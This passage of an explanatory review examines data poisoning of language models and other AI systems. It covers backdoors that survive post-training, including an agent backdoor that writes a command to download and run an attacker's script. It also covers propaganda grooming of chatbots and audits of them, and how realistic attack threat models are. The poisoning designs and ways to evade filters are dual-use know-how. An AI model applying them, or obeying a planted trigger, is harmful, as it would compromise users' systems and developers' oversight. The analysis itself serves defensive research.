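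The poisoned documents were written as conversations between a user and an assistant, in the templates of five public chat models. None of these matched the template that the researchers later used in post-training. They tested four goals, each in separate models:

| Goal | Trigger | Measure after post-training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Share of replies with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
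| Repeat the prompt, which may contain confidential instructions | Yes | Largest share of the prompt revealed in up to ten attempts | Above 1 billion parameters, more than a hand-written attack got from clean models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe replies | No consistent increase |
| Favour one product or give a false comparison | No | Share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's answer | Higher than in clean models |

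Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. Three of the four attacks met this standard, but their effects varied widely in strength. The gibberish backdoor worked almost every time in some models, and without the trigger their replies were no more garbled than a clean model's. The false comparisons only shifted the model's preferences, although the 7-billion-parameter model told a user that California is larger than Texas.

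Gibberish was the most successful goal, so the researchers repeated that attack with less poison. Results with 0.01% were similar to those with 0.1%. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but was not clearly effective at 0.0001%.

### Why the jailbreak failed

Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation of why the attack on safety training failed. In the first version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (October 2024), they wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*. In the version published in 2025, they wrote that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training.

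A model has to write a coherent answer to comply with a harmful request, and these models had seen few conversations apart from the poison. When the trigger was present, they often drifted into incoherent text, so the backdoor changed their behavior but not in the way the attacker wanted. Because the models never properly learned to comply, the experiment cannot show whether safety training would have stopped them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to comply may take more poison, and that a more capable model might learn it.

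### From gibberish to commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents that turn a user's request into a terminal command. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so they do not have to decide before training what harm it will do.

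Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% poison. Post-training had three stages, none of them poisoned. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal and coding tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then used 9,369 comparisons of safer and less safe replies. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with an automatic check that rewarded correct commands.

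The researchers compared two triggers. One is a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the company's computers, so the attacker would not need to insert anything after training.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose. For example, a note about a routine software change might mention that a certain path calls for the command. The table shows the results after all three stages, with 0.1% poison. "In 32" is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, and "single" is the share of all attempts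 that did.

| Trigger | Parameters | Declaration, in 32 | Declaration, single | Demonstration, in 32 | Demonstration, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
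| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% by the 32-attempt measure.

Supervised fine-tuning exposed the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and the file path, the 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It barely changed after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Hu and colleagues explain that the base model does not know the test's chat template until fine-tuning teaches it to answer in that format. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

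Standard capability benchmarks would not have revealed the poison either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

### One success in 32 attempts

The chance that an agent obeys the trigger on a single attempt is 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. The 92.7% and 10.5% figures are higher because they count whether at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

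Their measure repeats the same request, though, and real users make different ones. Suppose each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The measured figure was only 10.5%, so the successes must cluster in certain requests and training runs. Where the rare string worked at all, it worked in about one attempt in six (1.8 ÷ 10.5). Against a model with a 1.8% average, an attacker who reached 32 different requests chosen at random would have about a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.8% for an attacker with only one attempt. The best measure therefore depends on how often the trigger appears and in how many situations.

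An attempt also counted as a success if the agent wrote the command, even if no computer ran it. A separate language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands would have worked if pasted into a terminal. A real agent may run in an isolated environment or have to ask the user before downloading and running a script. Hu and colleagues recommend such safeguards because they do not depend on finding the poison or knowing the trigger.

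### Stated rules and demonstrations

Declarations worked much better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like the conversations in which the agent will later encounter the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response to a certain kind of conversation, and clean conversations can then overwrite that response, while a declaration teaches something closer to a fact. Clean training shows the agent how to write commands but never contradicts the fact, so the agent can apply it in a template that the attacker never saw.

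The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the two kinds of poison differed in other ways. The declarations came in 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages, while the demonstrations came in only 20. The demonstrations were also wrapped in 32 public chat templates, none of which the agent would use, so the models may have tied the response to those templates. Whatever the cause, the result is bad for filtering, because a developer can search for fake conversations with an assistant, but a note about a file path looks like any other technical writing.

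### Was the path or the request the trigger?

The file path worked about 28 times as often as the rare string in single attempts (50.9% against 1.8%). Part of the difference may come from the test requests. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string with everyday tasks such as finding files, and rejected any that asked the agent to download or install something. They tested the file path with setup requests, including one to prepare a group of servers "using the remote setup script". Downloading and running a script is a natural answer to that request, so the poison only had to supply the attacker's address.

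The response also extended to paths that were not in the poison. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison. Clean models never wrote the attacker's command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the everyday tasks when the rare string was missing.

Hu and colleagues do not describe a test of the same setup request with a different company's name in the path. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 50.9% depends on the word "anthropic" and how much on a request for a remote script. If the request matters more, the backdoor would affect more users but would also be easier to discover.

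### What 500,000 tokens can do

Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model. Their lowest rate was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens from 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. At the same length, 0.1% poison would take about 500,000 documents.

The 500,000 tokens are close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor, but the backdoor here was barely detectable. After post-training, 14 of 1,000 requests with the trigger (1.4%) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, and about 22 of the 32,000 total attempts (0.07%) produced it. The same tasks without the trigger never did.

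A run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8% in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of these rates and attribute the reversal to chance. The runs show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but they are too few to show how the amount of poison affects its strength. In five more runs with 250 short documents each, across the two triggers and three model sizes, the agents never produced the command after post-training.

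### Why the studies disagree

Zhang's demonstrations of gibberish survived almost perfectly, while Hu's demonstrations of a command nearly always failed. Each made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and used chat templates that the developer did not. The difference is most likely due to the behaviour being taught. Gibberish is easy to learn because any random characters will do, whatever the user asked. Hu's agent has to reproduce an exact address inside a working command. It also has to write that command instead of the one it learned in fine-tuning, which included more than 40,000 examples of requests paired with commands.

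In the toy model, a brand preference planted without a trigger is part of b, which ordinary post-training can change directly. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that planted brand preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that similar preferences persisted, but they used different fine-tuning data and larger models, and counted any measurable difference as persistence. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

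Evidence about model size is also mixed. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were easier to attack, and the researchers suspect that larger models retain rare associations better. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only when the attack aimed to make the model repeat its prompt. Both teams trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. In Hu's study, the ratio fell from about 167 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest.

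Some of Hu's extra runs kept this ratio at about 25 and used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string. After post-training, the 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. With one run per size, chance could explain most of these differences, but the results don't support the idea that the attack gets steadily stronger as models and datasets grow together. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but nobody has published a test of that.

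### What a frontier test would need

The developer of a frontier model could run a much better test than these researchers could afford. Zhang and colleagues pretrained for only about 5% as long as the full run of OLMo, the open model whose training code they used. Hu's agents were weak. Even the clean 4-billion-parameter agent matched the reference command exactly in only 11.9% of test tasks. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

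A realistic test would add the poison before data curation, so that the filters have a chance to remove it. It would then use the developer's full training process and measure the backdoor after every stage, since supervised fine-tuning can make a hidden backdoor visible. The developer would need to vary the number and kind of poisoned documents, and report results for both single and repeated attempts. Each test request would need a matching version that differs only in the trigger. If the backdoor seemed to have disappeared, a further round of ordinary fine-tuning would show whether it could return.

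Repeating a frontier training run for every setting would cost far too much. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers instead add harmless backdoors, at different poison rates, to large training runs they already plan. A single run could test many backdoors. For example, 20 invented words could each trigger a different harmless phrase, with 250 poisoned documents for some words and 25,000 for others. The developer could then see which backdoors survived safety training.

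However, safety training isn't designed to discourage harmless phrases. In the toy model, it would leave b almost unchanged, so the harmless backdoor might survive where a harmful one would not. To measure how well safety training removes harmful behaviour, the developer would also have to plant harmful behaviour in a model that they keep isolated and never release.

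## Are people already trying to shape training data, and does it work?

Researchers who poison their own models know what they planted and can train a clean model for comparison. Nobody outside an AI company can do that with a commercial chatbot. Reports about poisoned chatbots therefore often merge three claims: that somebody published a lot of text, that a chatbot repeated it, and that the chatbot repeated it because it was trained on it. There is good evidence of mass publication and some evidence of repetition, but very little evidence that training was the cause.

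### A false story that spread within a day

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on a personal website. The article ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put its writer first and cited a made-up championship. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking.

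Despite the title of Schneier's post, this almost certainly didn't involve training, because no company collects data, trains a model and releases it within a day. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. A program copies text from the search results into the model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on that text without any change to its weights. Anyone who gets a page into the search results can therefore change a chatbot's answers without poisoning its training data. The effect ends when the page drops out of the results or the company blocks the site.

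A tester can separate the two causes by comparing how often a model repeats a claim under different conditions:

> effect of search = (rate with search on) − (rate with search off)
> effect of training on the planted text = (rate with search off) − (rate with search off for the same model trained without that text)

Anyone who can switch off a chatbot's search, or run an open model offline, can measure the effect of search, but measuring the effect of training requires a second training run for comparison. The comparison matters because a model can state a falsehood it has never read. If a user asks why a president banned an app that he didn't ban, the model may accept the premise and invent a reason. Outsiders can partly check for this by asking about equally specific falsehoods that nobody has published. Dates also help, since a model cannot have learned a claim in training if it first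 appeared after the developer stopped collecting data.

### How much the Pravda network publishes

Most reports of poisoned chatbots concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The sites automatically translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and republish it for dozens of countries. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 97 distinct sites in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025).

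The often-quoted estimate of 3.6 million articles a year also comes from the American Sunlight Project. Its researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. A single Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. Another site outside the sample, aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, and adding it raises the estimate to about 9 million. The network clearly publishes an enormous amount, but 3.6 million is a rough projection from a few days in early 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, later presented it as the number of articles published in 2024.

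Output also varies over time. The German Pravda site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

### Who are the articles for?

The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text to make language models more likely to reproduce a certain view. It considered this one of three possible motives for the Pravda network. The other two were reaching more people and making claims seem more credible by having them appear in many places.

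The main evidence for grooming is that the sites serve human readers badly. They have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. This suggests that the operators want machines to read the sites, but those machines could as easily be search engine crawlers as crawlers that collect training data.

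Some Russian propagandists have stated their aims more directly. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, from the Ukrainian outlet Главком, summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents describe plans, so they are good evidence of intent but don't show that any model changed.

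### NewsGuard's 33%

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. According to the full text, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, they asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three ways: with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 rebutted it and 82 did neither.

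Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and at least one of those answers rebutted the claim. So most of the answers that repeated a claim contained no link to the network. In one that did, the chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit, so it must have found the article through search.

NewsGuard's audit opens by saying the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", but later explains grooming as saturating their training data. Meduza (2025) then reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data, and Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes the same claim. NewsGuard had not tested whether training caused any of the answers.

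### Lower rates and gaps in coverage

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found that chatbots repeated false claims far less often. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

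The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. In one of its published examples, NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes-or-no answer. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious.

Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Those last three never led to a Pravda citation. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. They doubt that the network deliberately targets these voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether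 or not Western media cover the subject.

Data voids are a plausible explanation for the citations, but they don't rule out manipulation. Someone who invents a story that no newspaper covers creates a void and fills it at the same time. The study is also weak evidence about training, because a model that learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from training, other websites or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims.

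Chatbots' answers also change as coverage improves. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that, in an informal test in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity about a false claim can fill a data void, so repeating an old audit with the same questions may make chatbots look more reliable than they are on new claims.

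### Later audits

Maristany de las Casas tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages for *Talking points* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. The questions covered five topics related to the war in Ukraine, and each was asked in a neutral, a biased and a malicious version. In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

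| Audit | Models or chatbots | Answers | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 450 | Repeats a false claim spread by the Pravda network | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 300 | Cites a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | 5 | 3,000 | Supports or amplifies the group's claims | About 17% |
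| GDI | 2 | 256 | Repeats a contested or false claim | 70–71% |

The audits used different kinds of questions, so these rates do not form a trend. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its 70% comes from topics where chatbots are weakest. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones. These citations don't necessarily mean the chatbots endorsed the sources.

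The Pravda network appeared rarely in some of these results. Only two links in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit led to it, and NDR found that chatbots cited it in response to 2 of 30 queries. GDI attributes its results to what the models found through search. Demos also warns of "RAG poisoning", in which propagandists place false material on respectable-looking sites so that chatbots with web search will treat it as reliable. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved text to a model's prompt. Maristany de las Casas writes that too little data is available to tell whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

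Some people follow chatbots' links to these sites. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, reports at least 300,000 visits from AI tools to sanctioned Russian or pro-Kremlin media between October and December 2025. ChatGPT sent more than 88,000 visits to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, a small share of RT's total traffic. These figures show which sites chatbots link to, but they don't measure what the models learned in training.

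A developer may also build propaganda or censorship into a chatbot. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six models about seven Russian disinformation narratives in three languages. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. In one recorded case, it answered a question about the Bucha massacre correctly, then replaced the answer with a refusal. It looks like the company added a filter, since poisoned training data would not normally make a chatbot withdraw a finished answer.

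### What did a model learn without search?

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) came closer to testing the training data itself. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), it searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 up to November 2024 and roughly 40,000 up to November 2025. A single Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it.

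DFRLab tested whether such text had reached a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open Meta model without post-training, the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it could write the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. A model is very unlikely to guess an entire article, so Meta's training data almost certainly contained this text.

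The result does not show that the Pravda network has influenced a model. Most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends, so DFRLab could not test them properly. RT also publishes for human readers, so its article may not have been an attempt to influence AI. A model can memorise an article without presenting its claims as true when asked about them. Llama's training data may also have included rebuttals.

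DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The model could not have learned most pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, because Common Crawl had saved them without their text, as it had with most of the advertisements that Graf and colleagues looked for. But the model reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster almost verbatim.

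Wikipedia is another possible route into training data. An earlier DFRLab report, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites. A developer who blocks those sites could still train on the Wikipedia articles that repeat their claims.

DFRLab concludes that training data has already been compromised and that only full retraining can fix a model that has absorbed such content. It cites the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues, but that result concerns a backdoor. A false story about Ukraine has no rare trigger and usually competes with accurate reporting. Full retraining may not always be necessary, since ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

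Obscure claims face the least competition from accurate text, so if training on Pravda articles affects a model, the effect should be strongest on the same narrow questions for which a search finds Pravda pages. Either training or search could therefore explain the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues observed, and only a test without search could distinguish between them.

### Medical falsehoods in a controlled experiment

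In a *Nature Medicine* study cited in Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to repeat medical errors. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could attribute the change to the poison rather than to search results.

For comparison, suppose the 40,000 archived Pravda pages contain 500 tokens each and all survive filtering. They would make up 0.001% of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. Many would probably be removed as duplicates, since the network often publishes the same text on several sites. The remaining articles would cover many subjects, so each false claim would make up a much smaller share of the corpus. The medical experiment shows that a tiny amount of false text can affect a model, but not that a propaganda network has managed to do so.

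Vectra AI, a security company, checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens. It cites malware that researchers found in a popular Hugging Face repository in May 2026 as a sign that the threat is real. But malware in a downloaded file attacks the user's computer, which is a different problem from poisoned training examples.

### Poison Fountain and protest poisoning

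Some people openly encourage others to poison training data. The Poison Fountain project, reported in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of false or harmful information. According to Futurism, owners can hide these links, and the project promises a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, including faulty code. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work in AI conceived the project to weaken AI models and draw attention to their vulnerabilities.

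Poison Fountain is part of a wider protest against companies that collect online work without permission. Artists with a similar aim use Nightshade, which makes small changes to pictures to mislead image generators. These artists alter work they would publish anyway, whereas Poison Fountain supplies material made only to damage models.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a model, but there are reasons to expect the effect to be small. The project aims to cause general damage. Halder and colleagues found that such damage shrinks as the poison's share of the training data falls, and Poison Fountain's share of a large corpus would probably be tiny. If the errors vary from page to page, their effects may also partly cancel out. Developers could block the pages once they identified where the material came from.

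Poisoning might also harm people the protesters are not targeting. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and those who release open models are more likely to use public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously. The large companies that protesters object to can better afford to remove the poison. Programmers who accept a faulty suggestion from a poisoned model would also suffer, although they had no say in how its developer collected the data. The protest may still cost large companies money without damaging their models, because they have to pay for the filtering.

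## How realistic are the attacks studied in research?

Evidence about poisoning in deployed models is scarce, so estimates of the risk must rely mostly on laboratory experiments. In these experiments, researchers choose the victim model, the data and the attacker's powers, and small choices can change the results a lot.

### Four attacks under the same conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers: feature collision, Convex Polytope, and the correct-label backdoors by Turner and by Saha. The original tests differed too much to show which attack was strongest. For example, Convex Polytope could change each colour value by at most about 25 out of 255, while feature collision had no fixed limit and sometimes left a picture unrecognisable.

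The researchers first reproduced each attack under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. They also designed a common benchmark. In its main test of models trained from scratch, the attacker may alter 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, changing each colour value by at most 8, and the victim uses ordinary data augmentation. The researchers pick the target and the pictures to alter at random. The table shows success rates over 100 trials.

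| Attack | Original conditions | With data augmentation | Unfamiliar architecture | Benchmark, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 16% | 0.7% |
| Turner's backdoor | 86% | 1% | 86% | 1.0% |
| Saha's backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2% | 2.7% |

The augmentation test also used a more common training algorithm for the first two attacks. Turner's backdoor had already been tested on an unfamiliar architecture in the original conditions, so its figure in that column did not change. For Convex Polytope with augmentation, the paper reports 19% in the text but 12% in its tables.

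The last column makes poisoning look weaker than it is. Three of the four attacks were designed for victims who fine-tune a pretrained network, so we should expect them to fail when the victim trains from scratch. Turner's attack was designed for training from scratch, but Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it with a trigger in one corner instead of the four-corner version meant to withstand augmentation.

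Newer attacks did better. *Witches' Brew* succeeded in 26% of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 trials in which the victim trained a network from scratch. Its success rate was 45% when the victim used the same architecture as the attacker and 8% when the victim used the least similar one. When the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker had a copy of, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time with 25 poisoned pictures among 2,500. Its success rate fell to 8.5% on networks the attacker had not seen.

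### What practitioners say about their data

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. 71.6% of them said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% said outsiders could access both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attack usually requires.

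An attacker may also change public data before a company collects it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the budgets in earlier research. In 13 of 16 papers on general damage, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered even more. At most 10.7% of respondents took 10–30% of their data from public sources, while 20.4% took less than 10% and 30.3% took none. The researchers conclude that academic work is often too generous to the attacker.

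The real gap is probably wider, because one attacker cannot control every public source. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 pictures per class.

But the survey may also understate access. It counted clients and employees as insiders, although some of the attackers described earlier are users or contractors. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other companies, so poison in those models' pretraining data could reach them even if their own data was closed. The survey covers ordinary industrial AI in mid-2023, often with small datasets, and provides little evidence about companies that train large language models on the web.

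### Fear of poisoning and evidence of it

Researchers often justify work on poisoning by citing *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews with 28 organisations conducted for Microsoft. Each organisation named the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and four chose backdoored models. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that companies are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats, but ten answers are weak evidence for that claim.

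The question was also about damage, not likelihood. One financial company mentioned Tay as the kind of attack it feared, although the public evidence that users poisoned Tay is weak. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, and 22 of the 25 that answered said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The interviews therefore show concern and poor preparation, but not how often poisoning happens. A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found some cases of poisoning in practice.

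### Would an attacker choose poisoning?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers compare costs and benefits and usually pick the simplest method that works. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 20% included experiments on real systems. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

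Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, which leaves out people and time. In a competition to get phishing pages past automated detectors, the winners sent 320 queries and the third-placed entrant sent 608. But the winners were two people who finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant was one person who finished after 12.

The number of poisoned examples can be a misleading measure of an attack's difficulty. Fifty optimised pictures may be harder to make than 500 simple ones if the attacker has to train surrogate models to design them. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim this week will do better to publish a page that its search tool finds than to poison its training data and wait for the next training run.

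Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies concern attacks on trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning. The researchers found no incident in the AI Incident Database that involved computing gradients, but they admit that investigators may be unable to recognise such an incident.

### Which way the assumptions err

A budget stated as a percentage can overstate or understate the threat. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures. The success rate of Turner's backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, while that of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%. Language-model backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of model size, so percentages understate the threat to large models. For attacks that aim to cause general damage, the percentage matters, and a budget of 10–30% greatly overstates what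 an attacker on the open web could control.

Attacks that optimise their poison usually look more effective when the attacker is assumed to know the clean data. In the original tests of feature collision and Saha's backdoor, the attacker designed the poison on a network already trained on the victim's data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the network on a different dataset, the success rates of these attacks fell to 16% and 25% respectively, although Convex Polytope's rose to 100%. The assumption does not affect attacks that use a fixed trigger.

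An attacker can make up for missing knowledge, but this can require a lot of poisoned data. Designing feature-collision poison on several architectures at once raised its success rate in the benchmark's black-box test from 17% to 69%. The attack required 250 poisoned pictures, as many as a whole class contained.

Experiments that omit data curation overestimate the attacker's success most when the poison comes from the open web. For example, extraction and filtering remove most posted comments, but a contractor whose examples go straight into a fine-tuning set loses far fewer. Curation may also miss poison designed to survive it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that withstood 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

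Tests that stop after pretraining also tend to overstate how well an attack works, since clean post-training can suppress a backdoor. But they can miss a backdoor that fine-tuning would expose, as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

It is reasonable to assume that somebody can insert the trigger after deployment if the model is a public chatbot, because the attacker can type it. The same assumption overstates the attacker's access if the model reads only a company's internal files, unless those files already contain the trigger. The size of the trigger also matters in physical attacks. Saha's backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, but only 20% of the time with a 3 × 3 patch, which would be easier to hide.

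Attacks without a trigger have a similar problem, because the attacker has to predict the exact input, and a real photograph would rarely match the prediction exactly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture from left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 40%.

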